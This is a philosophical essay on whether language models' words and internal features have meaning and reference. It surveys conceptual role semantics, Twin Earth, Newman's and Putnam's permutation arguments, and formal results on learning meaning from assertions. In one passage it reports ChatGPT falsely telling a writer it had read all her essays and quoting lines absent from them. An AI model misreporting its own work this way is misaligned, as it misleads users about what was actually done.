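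The relations among the gate's voltages don't even settle which connective it computes. If an engineer reads low voltage as "true" instead of high voltage, the same gate computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Chalmers's version avoids this problem because it mentions accepting, which is different from rejecting. The case of "and" therefore shows that role can fix meaning in a system that already accepts some things and infers others. Whether a language model is such a system is a further question.

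### Meaning without reference

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) applies the theory to language models and uses it to answer Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. The octopus can't pick out a coconut, but this shows that it lacks meanings only if meaning comes from reference. Piantadosi and Hill think that many words don't get their meaning that way. "Justice" and "wit" have no obvious referent, and people understand "perpetual motion machine" even though nobody could build one. A treaty is also more than the paper it's written on, since it stays in force after someone burns the paper.

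Their best example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps out of glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. People who know the term could recognise these as stamps without having considered them before. They know, roughly, that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards came along, it was obvious that you could buy stamps with them, because the idea of a stamp was tied to payment and not to coins. Similarly, most people who have learned *f* = *ma* can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they know how the three quantities depend on one another.

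These examples show that a word's meaning is more than its referent. They give weaker support to the idea that a system could have meanings without any of its words referring to anything. "Perpetual motion machine" has no referent, but machines exist, and people understand the phrase by combining words they already know. The account of stamps likewise relies on an understanding of letters and payment. If every word in the explanation gets its meaning from further words, the learner is back on Harnad's merry-go-round. Piantadosi and Hill make the more limited claim that reference is one optional part of a word's role, important for some words and not for others. They grant that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like.

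If meaning is role, we can't tell from a model's training data, architecture or training objective whether its internal states have meaning. We have to examine how those states are related to each other. This makes their theory especially relevant to interpretability because, unlike most theories in this debate, it applies directly to features.

They also explain how text could be enough to learn from. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so the text contains evidence of how those concepts are related, much as the moon's movements contain evidence about gravity. They cite a 1980 physics paper by Norman Packard and colleagues, who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one.

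The analogy makes it plausible that a model can learn inferential roles from text, but it also shows that the model might not learn what the symbols refer to. An astronomer who works out gravity from the moon's path knows that the numbers are positions of the moon. Without that knowledge, the astronomer could derive an equation from the numbers but not a theory about the moon. Packard's method likewise recovers the shape of a system's behaviour without identifying the system.

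### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth is the standard objection to the view that role determines reference. In the version retold in Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers contain XYZ, a compound other than H₂O that looks and behaves like water. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth draw all the same inferences with the word "water", but her word refers to H₂O and her counterpart's refers to XYZ.

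The same thought experiment works for text-only models. If the two planets produced the same texts, training on either planet's texts from the same random seed would yield identical models. A direction active on "water" in one model would also be active on "water" in the other. Whatever makes one of those directions, and not the other, about H₂O therefore lies outside the activations.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a more extreme case than Twin Earth, in which the training text is in a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings. They assume that the text has the same statistics as English text and conclude that the model would learn the same weights. It isn't obvious that such a language is possible, because people write about what happens around them, and text about quite different things would normally have different statistics. Twin Earth avoids this problem because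 XYZ behaves like water in every way that a writer who knew no chemistry could record.

Piantadosi and Hill say that when people discovered the composition of water, they enriched the concept and even revised what the word referred to. If reference follows belief in this way, Twin Earth is a weaker objection to their view. Mandelkern and Linzen disagree, holding that chemists found out what "water" had referred to all along. Their account fits better with how people talk. A chemist who finds that the liquid in an old bottle labeled "water" isn't H₂O will say that it never was water, whatever the person who labeled it believed.

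A more promising reply divides meaning into two factors, role and reference. The two speakers share the role, which explains why both of them reach for a glass when they are thirsty. Reference depends on their surroundings, so labeling a feature "water" implies more than anyone can learn by examining the model alone. This matters little for AI safety, since a safety team rarely needs to distinguish H₂O from a perfect imitation. It would be a serious problem if the same role also fitted things that were nothing like water.

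### Holism

If all of a symbol's relations contribute to its role, a change to any of them changes its meaning. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, describes this as the view that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. Someone who accepts a sentence and later rejects it has changed what they would infer from it. For the holist, the sentence therefore no longer means what it did when they accepted it, so it is hard to see how anyone could change their mind. Agreement and translation become puzzling for the same reason.

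The problem has practical consequences for language models, because another round of training can slightly shift many internal relations. If any shift changes a feature's meaning, a feature that meant deception before the training means something else afterward, and no finding about one model's features applies to the next model.

One alternative to holism is molecularism, the view that only a small part of the web of inferences determines a word's meaning. "Chase", for example, might just mean "try to catch". Molecularism suits "and", which needs only two rules, but there is no agreed short list of inferences that everyone must draw to mean water. According to Block, holists can talk about degrees of similarity in meaning instead of sameness, adopt a two-factor theory, or accept that changing one's beliefs and changing one's meanings are the same thing.

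Degrees of similarity suit neural networks, whose internal relations are numerical. They also fit Piantadosi and Hill's view that a concept grows richer as it gains connections, without ever crossing a line from meaningless to meaningful. But comparing roles one state at a time is circular. Suppose we say that two models' states for water have similar roles because each is strongly linked to a state for rain. This assumes that the two rain states already match, which also depends on their roles. Researchers can avoid the circle by using data to compare the two patterns as wholes and look for a matching of their parts that lines them up. A good match would show that the two models share roles, though both might still lack referents.

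### Association and inference

Conceptual role semantics explains meaning in terms of inferences, and several critics doubt that a language model makes any. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* questions whether the theory applies, arguing that a model's processing doesn't resemble what the theory describes. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, which is different from learning that Paris is the capital. They agree with Piantadosi and Hill that models have systematic relations among their states, but argue that these relations don't amount to human meaning, because conceptual roles in humans also depend on sensory experience and social norms.

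Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate the contrast with directions in New York. When Sita is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU, she remembers where the F train goes and which station is near the university, whereas a model only calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

This comparison describes Sita in terms of beliefs but the model in terms of arithmetic, and a description of Sita's neurons wouldn't mention trains either. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives a reason to think models do more than store associations. They are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they need some other way to guess a missing word in a physics textbook, and he thinks such guessing requires a grasp of how concepts are related. This is good evidence against pure memorisation, but it doesn't settle whether what models do instead counts as inference.

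In an example from Søgaard, two models both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on a link between slamming and doors and the other on a link between Benny and doors. If we replace Benny with Anna, only the first link still supports "door". A theory that explains meaning by role counts these models as different, because a role includes what would have happened in other circumstances. An experimenter can find out which model is which.

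Inferences also have a direction. "Rex is a dog" supports "Rex is an animal", but not the reverse. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself show which way an inference runs. Piantadosi and Hill don't address this when they cite the geometry of word vectors as evidence about roles. Causal links from one state to another do have a direction, which makes them the better candidate for an inferential role.

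Floridi and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom grasping a concept means taking on commitments that other people can hold you to. A defender of conceptual role theory can reply that this is a different theory, about people in a community and not states in a brain. But Brandom's norms provide a standard for error, which role alone does not. Suppose a model's state for whales reliably leads to its state for fish. Either the model is wrong about whales, or the state means something like "large sea animal shaped like a fish" and the model is right. If the role includes every transition the model makes, Fodor's disjunction problem returns, because the mistakes then help determine the meaning. A conceptual role theorist has to say which transitions fix the meaning and which are errors, and nobody has done this for "whale", although logicians have for "and".

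### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen look for meaning outside the speaker. Borrowing another of Putnam's ideas, they imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this.

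Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false of Peano but true of Gödel. When Luke uses the name "Peano", he still refers to Peano, because his use belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to Peano. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "beech" still refers to the trees that experts call beeches, so they are wrong if they point at an elm and call it a beech.

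If Luke can refer to Peano while knowing so little about him, a model's lack of experience doesn't stop its words from referring. Its training text consists of words with histories of use, not bare shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer, which they think depends on whether the model counts as part of a speech community. That may require some minimal intention to use words as others do. Luke has this intention and ants lack it, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it.

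Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a word can refer without that intention. They distinguish a speaker who refers from an inscription that refers, and call the inscription's meaning derivative. For example, if a page of a biography falls into a malfunctioning photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to copy it.

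Lederman and Mahowald then consider programs that do slightly more than copy. A program that picks words at random from human text produces words that refer, but any sentence it produces is an accident, like a sand dune in the shape of writing. A program that takes a real sentence and swaps the names might output "Barack Obama was born in 1564." That sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the original's structure. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models reliably preserve intelligibility in a similar way, since they produce sensible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics that correlate with intelligibility. But a photocopier's copies are meaningful even though it responds only to ink.

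Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and state facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description plausibly fits Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name has no history of use for GPT-4 to inherit.

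Human intentions might still supply the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider the intentions of trainers, developers, users and readers, but doubt that any of these supply the reference. If a random process had typed the prompt, for example, "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre. They suggest that the model itself may intend the name to refer to him. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, and on this view such cases are evidence that models have intentions. A simpler explanation may be that the text around the name consists of old words with ordinary histories, and those words describe Robespierre.

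Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen that histories of use explain reference for names and perhaps kinds of stuff, but not for most words. The history of "democracy", for example, doesn't lead back to an object. "Here" refers to where the speaker is, and it is unclear where a language model is. They also describe two men hunting each other. One can say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but unathletically, though no single event could be both athletic and unathletic, or both skilful and not skilful. In their view, words connect first to structures in the mind, and refer only when people use them to refer.

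This theory is internalist, but it doesn't support the view that a model's internal relations give it meanings. Baggio and Murphy think that current models lack the cognitive systems that give human words their meaning. They allow only that a model's summary of some physics papers can be about electrons without the model referring to electrons, so readers can call the summary true or false. Internalists have to say what kind of inner organisation meaning requires, and they give different answers.

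### From words to features

On the outside view, a word in a model's output can refer even if the model's geometry contributes nothing to its reference. A photocopier, for example, can reproduce the name "Shakespeare" without having any representation of him. Baggio and Murphy mention a model trained on ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences. If the trails happened to match Wikipedia letter for letter, this model could have the same weights as one trained on Wikipedia. The outside view implies that "Peano" refers in the output of the model trained on Wikipedia but not in the output of the one trained on ant trails. Showing that a model's word refers therefore shows nothing about the model's features.

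It is also doubtful that features can inherit reference the way words do. A printed "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare because it is another instance of a word people have used to refer to him. No community has used a direction in activation space to talk about bridges. The closest thing to a word inside a model is a token's starting vector, but a feature can be active on many different words, and on each of them only in some contexts. Such a feature has no single word whose history it could share.

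Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that a system's store of information is about whatever is the main causal source of that information. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that effects don't generally represent their causes. They add that millions of people are named Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali were the main source of a model's information under that name, the model would be talking about him when it told some other Muhammad his credit score. The proposal might extend to features, but the causes of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge include the bridge, the people who wrote about it, and their sentences. Something has to make the feature about the bridge and not the sentences.

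Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that a chain of use can tie the word "Paris" to a city, but points out that the chain doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France from Paris, Texas, which must depend on something inside the model. Rhee suggests that training converts records of human talk about the world into stable numerical relations. On this view, the history of use determines what a word refers to, and the internal relations allow the model to use the word with that reference. Other philosophers add that an internal state has content only if training gave it the function of carrying that information, which is also a fact about the model's past. If this is right, internal relations are necessary for a feature to have content, but not sufficient.

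### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that nothing a language model writes means anything. They argue that an expression needs certain intentions behind it to have a literal meaning, and that language models don't have intentions of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita sees something in the window, thinks it is the animal, and says this. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means the equipment. They think that what Sita said is false, so her intention must have fixed what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could mean something else in some possible language, and something has to tie the speaker to one language.

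In support of the second premise, they argue that a model loses the relevant information when it converts text into numbers. It cuts text into tokens without regard to meaning and gives "bat" the same vector in both senses. The same architecture can also process proteins or brain scans, so the model has no information that its vectors stand for language.

The claim about "bat" is true only of the token's starting vector, since later layers give the two senses different vectors, as with "bank". Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, an early language model, in which the activations for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. Activations also preserve information about what speakers are trying to do. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used a probe trained on the activations of six models to tell whether the sender of a message wanted recognition or an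 evaluation. This is evidence against the claim that the information is gone, though it doesn't show that a model has intentions of its own.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of intentions also leaves room to argue that a language model's features have meaning, because it doesn't require conscious plans. They say that an implicit belief consists of internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things. An implicit intention is a connection from such a representation to behaviour. Probes and steering can help test whether a model has states like these. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could insist that the units must already be representations, but then the argument would depend on a separate account of what makes an internal state a representation.

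Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise. They think that social conventions and the mechanics of producing language can give a sentence its ordinary meaning even if the chatbot intends nothing. Even people sometimes say something other than what they had in mind. They add that the usual complaints about chatbots assume that the output has meaning. ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read every word of her essays, and it quoted lines that were not in them. Those statements were false only if the words had their normal meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that this is ersatz meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text.

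Even if the argument is sound, it applies to outputs, not inner states. Nobody intends their neurons to mean anything, so the content of inner states must come from something other than intention. To explain what Sita means, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that she has a concept of the flying mammal, and she didn't give that concept its content by intending it. The idea of ersatz meaning is a greater worry for features, because a researcher who names a direction may be doing just what the chatbot's reader does.

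### A map of the positions

Søgaard identifies five standard positions on meaning in language models and adds a sixth. The positions differ over whether models have inferential meaning, whether models also have reference, and whether that reference comes from their internal structure or from outside. The philosopher Patrick Butlin is among those who hold the fifth position. He thinks chatbots can refer to things because they learn from the people they talk to.

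| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference from internal structure | Reference from outside | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | Searle, Bender and Koller |
| 2 | yes | no | no | Rapaport, Piantadosi and Hill, Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | earlier papers by Søgaard |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald |
| 5 | yes | no | chatbots only | Butlin |
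| 6 | yes | yes | yes | Søgaard |

Some of these placements are debatable. Piantadosi and Hill say that the right relations let one determine what a word refers to, which leans towards the third position. Baggio and Murphy's doubts about current models lean towards the first.

Søgaard rejects the fifth position with a thought experiment. A developer fine-tunes a model for conversation, but the model is already so good that the training changes none of its parameters. On Butlin's view the chatbot can refer and the identical original can't, which Søgaard finds absurd. But Twin Earth and the vending machine in Panama were meant to illustrate differences of this kind. Søgaard's own sixth position also lets outside factors contribute to reference, so it is hard to see how he can rule out such differences in general.

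He has a better objection to relying on history alone. A model that has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops has the same causal connection to human text as a good model. Lederman and Mahowald can accept that this model's individual words refer, just as the words on a photocopy do. But that reply doesn't help with features, because a criterion for their meaning is useless if it ignores what the model has learned.

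The sixth position holds that internal structure fixes some concepts, such as colours, and that chains of use fix others, such as names. How a feature could get its content would then depend on what it is about. A feature for red might get its content from its place among the features for other colours. A feature for Peano probably couldn't get its content that way, because Luke's case shows that even a person's beliefs can fit the wrong mathematician.

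Søgaard bases the internal half of his account on evidence that the arrangement of a model's vectors can be aligned with arrangements from other languages, images and brain recordings. He calls this weak reference because the alignment connects the model to another representation of the world, not to the world itself. Philosophers since Max Newman in 1928 have objected that structural matches are too easy to find to determine what a symbol refers to. Søgaard answers that they are harder to find when the measure of distance is chosen in advance.

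## Formal arguments about how far relations fix what symbols stand for

Newman aimed his objection at Bertrand Russell, who argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can infer the structure of the world beyond our perceptions but not the qualities of anything in it. The proposal that a text-only model's vectors stand for colours or cities because of how the vectors are arranged resembles Russell's view, since the model has the arrangement but no direct contact with colours or cities.

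### Newman's objection

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, starts by defining what it means for two systems to have the same structure. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line whenever those two people know each other, the people and the dots have the same structure. This is because we can pair people and dots one to one so that two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots. The people and their acquaintance don't have to resemble the dots and lines.

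Now suppose that all we know about some outside things is that some relation holds among them with the same structure as a certain drawing. Newman's point is that we then know almost nothing. The proof is short:

1. Draw any pattern of lines among four dots.
2. Take any four things, such as a spoon, the moon, Napoleon and the number 7, and pair them with the dots however you like.
3. Define a relation R by saying that two of the things stand in R exactly when a line joins their dots.
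4. R holds among the four things, and it has the structure of the drawing.

The third step is legitimate because Russell's own logic counts any set of pairs as a relation. If there are more than four things, R can leave out the rest. Any collection with enough members can therefore have a relation with this structure, so from the claim that some such relation holds, we learn only about the number of things.

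Newman anticipated the objection that R is only a list of pairs and not a real relation. He imagines four objects named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and asks for a relation that links *a* to each of the others but links none of the others together. A list of pairs would meet this condition, but so would "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which is a real relation, though a trivial one. A defender of Russell could insist that the relation be important. But Newman says we can't compare the importance of two relations if we know only which things they link. He concludes that Russell has to claim direct knowledge of at least one relation in the outside world, such as nearness in space and time.

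Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two structuralist claims. The first is that some relations or other make a theory true, which reduces to a claim about how many objects there are. The second is that the objects stand in a definite structure of relations, leaving open only which objects they are, and this is far from trivial. For language models, the claim that "these vectors mirror something" is empty until someone specifies which outside relation the distances between them are supposed to mirror, at which point it can be false.

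### Putnam's permutations

In *Realism and Reason* (1977) and later work, Hilary Putnam used arguments about how many ways a language can be interpreted to attack a view he called metaphysical realism. The simplest argument starts with a language under its correct interpretation and then rearranges all the referents. Philosophers usually credit it to Putnam, though John Wallace had worked out a version in the mid-1970s.

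Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, describes the construction. Choose a permutation P, a reshuffling that sends each thing in the world to some thing, with no two things going to the same place and no place left empty. Then reinterpret the language as follows:

- A name that referred to *x* now refers to P(*x*).
- A predicate that applied to certain things now applies to whatever P sends those things to.
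- A relational word that held between *x* and *y* now holds between P(*x*) and P(*y*).

Under the original interpretation, "Felix is a cat" is true if Felix is among the cats. Under the new one, it is true if P(Felix) is among the things that P sends the cats to. The two conditions are equivalent because P never sends two objects to the same object. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep their truth values because those depend only on the truth of their parts. Sentences with "something" and "everything" also keep theirs, because P reaches every object, so these words range over the same objects as before. Every sentence keeps its truth value, although "cat" may now apply to cherries. By choosing a suitable reshuffling for each possible circumstance, one can also preserve the conditions under which each sentence would be true.

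Putnam did not accept that reference is this indeterminate, as Tim Button notes in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*. Williams's *The Inscrutability of Reference* (2005) treats the argument as a problem for particular theories, especially interpretationism, which holds that words refer to whatever the best overall interpretation assigns them. If the best interpretation only has to get whole sentences right, there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. A theory that determines reference in some other way may avoid this problem.

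The argument applies to language models. Reassigning what a model's vectors stand for doesn't change any of its numbers, so every distance, inference and prediction stays the same. A formal semantics for the model doesn't determine what the vectors stand for either. In *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) interpret each position in a vector as a property and the whole vector as referring to an object, and work out how a transformer's operations preserve or change these interpretations. They say that they take the interpretations as given and don't explain why a state has one content rather than another.

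Putnam's theorem contains a mistake. He claimed that any predicate which applies to some things but not to everything has a second interpretation that makes all the same sentences true. Barr's *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's* reports a counterexample by Ed Keenan. Take a world of two objects and the relation "is the same thing as". If we swap the objects, each is still the same thing as itself and different from the other, so the relation hasn't changed. Barr proves that Putnam's claim holds for infinite collections, in a language with no built-in sign for identity. But a permutation gives a relational word a new interpretation only if it changes the relation. If we keep the relation fixed, only the permutations that don't change it remain, and sometimes we can count them.

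### Four vectors and four colours

Suppose a model contains four vectors, v1 to v4, and we want to match each to a different colour from red, yellow, green and blue. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible assignments.

Suppose four vectors, each assigned to one of four colours, form a square, with neighbours 1 unit apart and opposite corners about 1.41 units apart. If we don't specify which relation between the colours the distances must match, Newman's proof applies and all 24 possible assignments fit, because for any of them we can define the "difference" between two colours as the distance between their vectors.

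Now suppose the outside relation is fixed in advance as how different two colours look to people, and that people's judgments also form a square, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue. The vector v1 can still take any of the four colours, but its opposite, v3, must then take the opposite colour. That leaves two colours for v2, and v4 gets the last one, so 4 × 2 = 8 assignments fit. Red, yellow, green, blue fits, and so does yellow, green, blue, red. Red, green, yellow, blue fails because v1 and v2 are 1 apart, while red and green are 1.41 apart. The eight assignments correspond to the ways of turning or flipping a square, which are exactly the permutations that preserve the distances.

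The eight come from the symmetry of the square. In a less regular arrangement, the colours might lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 4 and 6, with v1 to v4 spaced in the same way.

| | red | yellow | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| yellow | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| green | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| blue | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

All six distances are different. The vectors v1 and v2 are 1 apart, so they must be red and yellow, and v1 and v4 are 6 apart, so they must be red and blue, each in some order. Only red belongs to both pairs, so v1 is red, v2 is yellow, and v4 is blue. That leaves green for v3, so only one of the 24 possible assignments fits.

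This answers the worry about the octopus and the coconut, provided that the distances are irregular enough and the octopus already has the right things and the right relation among them. Researchers test whether the vectors of real models are that irregular by hiding the pairing and trying to recover it.

### The same distances among cities

In the last case, the assignment is unique only among colours. Suppose four cities lie along a straight railway at 0, 100, 400 and 600 kilometres. In units of 100 kilometres, the distances between them match those in the table, and only one assignment of the vectors to the cities fits. So v1 stands for red if the vectors are about colours and for the city at 0 kilometres if they are about cities, and the distances don't favour either reading.

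Even in a very large model, more than one domain fits, because a domain made of numbers always does. A second domain is easy to find for four points. With thousands of vectors, it would be a remarkable coincidence if colours and cities had the same distances, but numbers fit without any coincidence. Newman quotes Russell's remark that one can always read a geometry as a theory about sets of numbers, by taking each point to be the list of its own coordinates. Russell called this reading legitimate but unimportant. The same reading is available for any model, since its vectors are lists of numbers. The arrangement of those lists matches itself perfectly, which is better than it will ever match human judgments about colour, so if the best structural match fixed the content, each vector would be about itself.

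So even if the symbols can be matched to the things in a domain in only one way that preserves their relations, something else must determine which domain they stand for. The replies to Newman and Putnam disagree about what that is.

### Fixed metrics and approximate matches

Søgaard replies to Newman that the metric (cosine distance) is fixed in advance, and also argues that the mappings between a model and the world are homomorphisms at best. A homomorphism preserves relations in one direction but may map different things to the same thing, so it is looser than the one-to-one matches in Newman's proof.

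Fixing the metric inside the model solves only half the problem. In the example, the distances among v1 to v4 were fixed from the start, but all 24 assignments still fitted as long as the relation among the colours was free. The number fell to 8 or 1 only when both sides were fixed. Søgaard does fix both, since the image representations and brain recordings he compares with language models have their own distances. This is enough for a researcher who decides beforehand to compare the vectors with people's colour judgments. The researcher's hypothesis could have failed, so a match is evidence for it. But the researcher's decision to look at colours isn't a fact about the model, so it can't make the model's states about colours.

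Allowing approximate matches can never reduce the number of assignments that fit, because every exact match also counts as an approximate one, and it can increase that number. Exactly one assignment fitted the irregular line, but if each distance may be off by up to 1 unit, three do: the original, the one that swaps red and yellow, and the one that reverses the whole line. Søgaard can fairly say that an approximate match between thousands of vectors and an independently chosen set of distances is unlikely to arise by chance, which makes finding one a substantial discovery but doesn't make the match unique.

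Søgaard also says that the objection doesn't apply to world models, because he defines a world model as a graph whose relations are interpretable. By this he means that some of them correspond to recognisable dimensions, such as distance in time or space. This blocks Newman's proof, which relied on relations nobody would recognise, but it does so by definition. If a link in the graph counts as "distance in space" because people recognise it as such, then people have supplied its content. If it counts as that for some other reason, we still need to know that reason to explain how the link gets its meaning.

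### Natural relations

David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), drew on the idea that some properties and relations are more natural than others because they mark real similarities among things. Being green is more natural than being grue, a property philosophers invented that combines green and blue in an arbitrary way. Sud describes the resulting theory, called reference magnetism, as combining two standards. An interpretation fits to the extent that it gives sentences meanings that match how people are disposed to use them. It is eligible to the extent that it assigns natural properties to words. The correct interpretation has the best combination of fit and eligibility. An interpretation on which "dog" applies to the number 2 may fit perfectly, but it is less eligible than the ordinary one.

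Putnam's standard answer to proposals of this kind was that they are "just more theory". If someone adds the sentence "words refer to natural properties", Putnam can reinterpret that sentence too. Lewis replied that the constraint requires the referents to be natural, whatever anyone says about them, and not just that a sentence saying so come out true. On this view, the world determines which relations are better candidates for reference, which is close to what Newman had dismissed as absurd when he considered important relations.

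In the colour example, naturalness reduces the number of possible assignments for the square from 24 to 8. How different two colours look is a more natural relation than "whatever links the colours I happened to pair with neighbouring vectors", so naturalness excludes relations made up to fit. It can't narrow the eight assignments to one, because they all use the same colours and the same relation. It also does badly on the choice between colours and cities. Distance along a railway is at least as natural a relation as the way colours look to one species, so if naturalness is the criterion, v1 probably stands for a railway terminus.

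Some philosophers doubt the theory even for human language. Sud argues that natural predicates are not enough, because "some" could still be given a radically different meaning without changing what the predicates mean. On a slightly stronger assumption, Sud argues, the predicates become indeterminate again too. To solve this, Sud proposes that the meanings of logical words can also be more or less natural. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Lewis on magnetism* that the theory is unattractive and was never Lewis's considered view, though other scholars dispute this.

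### Causes and anchors

A causal theory of reference would settle the colour example. Suppose the model has a camera and red light reliably activates v1, which anchors v1 to red. This cuts the square's eight possible assignments to two, because green must go opposite red, while yellow and blue can each take either remaining corner. Also anchoring yellow would leave one assignment. Anchoring green instead would not help, because red's position already determines green's. The anchor for red also gives us a reason to prefer the colour interpretation to the city one.

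No amount of internal geometry can therefore fix what the symbols stand for without an anchor, but once there is one anchor, the geometry can fix most of the rest. Harnad's cryptologists were in roughly this position, as they could decipher an ancient script by drawing on knowledge from elsewhere.

Putnam would say that "causes" is just another word to reinterpret. One can reply, as with naturalness, that the causal link fixes reference whether or not anybody describes it. Lewis allowed that "beech tree" might refer to beech trees partly because they are the causal source of a person's uses of the term. But a text-only model has no camera, and a causal path through the people who wrote its training text lies outside the model. Someone who relies on that path to answer Newman and Putnam gives up the claim that internal relations are enough.

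Other philosophers require that the model's processing be sensitive to the correspondence and that the correspondence explain the model's success. The spacing of four cities on a railway does not explain why a model correctly says which colours look alike, even if that spacing has the same structure. This requirement might therefore settle which domain the features represent, even if the model has no camera. Researchers can test parts of it by intervening on models.

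### Recovering meaning from assertions

The relations discussed so far have been distances. Text also contains many statements that two things are the same. Bender and Koller had already conceded that program code can contain such statements, in tests such as "assert x == 3". In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could learn from an unlimited number of assertions.

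The argument concerns formal languages in which each expression has a value that may depend on its context, meaning the text before and after it. The learner can give an oracle two expressions and a context, and the oracle reports whether the two have the same value there, but not what that value is.

Merrill and colleagues then define emulation using two programs. The first can query the oracle, and it turns each expression into a representation. The second has no access to the oracle. It takes two representations and a context, and determines whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages is emulatable if a single pair of such programs gives the right answer for every language in the class, in every context, for all expressions valid in that context. If the second program could query the oracle, it could get the answer directly. Its lack of access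 also resembles the situation of a trained model that no longer has access to its training text.

The positive result concerns languages that are strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are like this, since "2+6" is 8 in any longer sum. (Python isn't, because "x" can be 2 in one program and 5 in another.) For strongly transparent languages, emulation is always possible, and the method is simple:

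1. Put all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, with shorter ones first.
2. Given an expression, go down the list and ask the oracle whether each string has the same value as the expression.
3. Stop at the first yes, and use that string's position in the list as the representation.

The search always ends, because the expression itself is somewhere in the list. For "2+2", "1+3" and "4", it stops at "4", so all three get the same number. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value, so the second program only has to check whether two numbers are equal. Merrill and colleagues prove a similar result for any other relation between values, such as entailment, though the representations then become enormous.

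This supports a theory of meaning based on relations, but it doesn't answer Putnam's objection. If we permute the values so that "4" and "2+2" both stand for 9, and "9" stands for something else, all the oracle's answers stay the same, because two expressions have the same value after the permutation exactly when they had the same value before. The emulator learns which expressions have the same value but gets no information about what they stand for, and the theorem's definition of understanding doesn't require any.

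### Where assertions are not enough

For the negative result, Merrill and colleagues build a family of languages out of small Python programs. Each program contains a visible number *n* and defines a function, leq(), that returns whether *n* is less than M. The value of M is fixed within each language but differs between languages, and in one it is infinite. The learner isn't told which language it faces. It has to represent "leq()" and "True" so that the second program can determine, for any *n*, whether they have the same value.

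No learner can do this. Suppose M is infinite. Then leq() is always true, and the oracle answers yes whenever the learner asks whether leq() equals True. The learner has to stop asking at some point, so suppose the largest *n* it asked about was a million. All the answers would have been the same if M were 1,000,001, so the learner produces the same representations in both cases. But when *n* is two million, leq() is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,000,001. The second program therefore has to give different answers from identical inputs. The same problem arises however many questions the learner asks, because M could always be a finite number larger than any *n* it asked about.

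Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key because anyone who knows it can run all the programs, and nobody can recover it from assertions alone. They take the theorem to strengthen Bender and Koller's case. The theorem is correct, but the same problem arises for learners who have grounding. Someone who ran these programs on a real computer and watched them print "True" a million times also couldn't tell an infinite M from a very large one, because finite evidence never settles infinitely many cases. Saul Kripke made the same point about people with his example of "quaddition", which agrees with addition for all the numbers anyone has ever added and gives 5 for extremely large ones.

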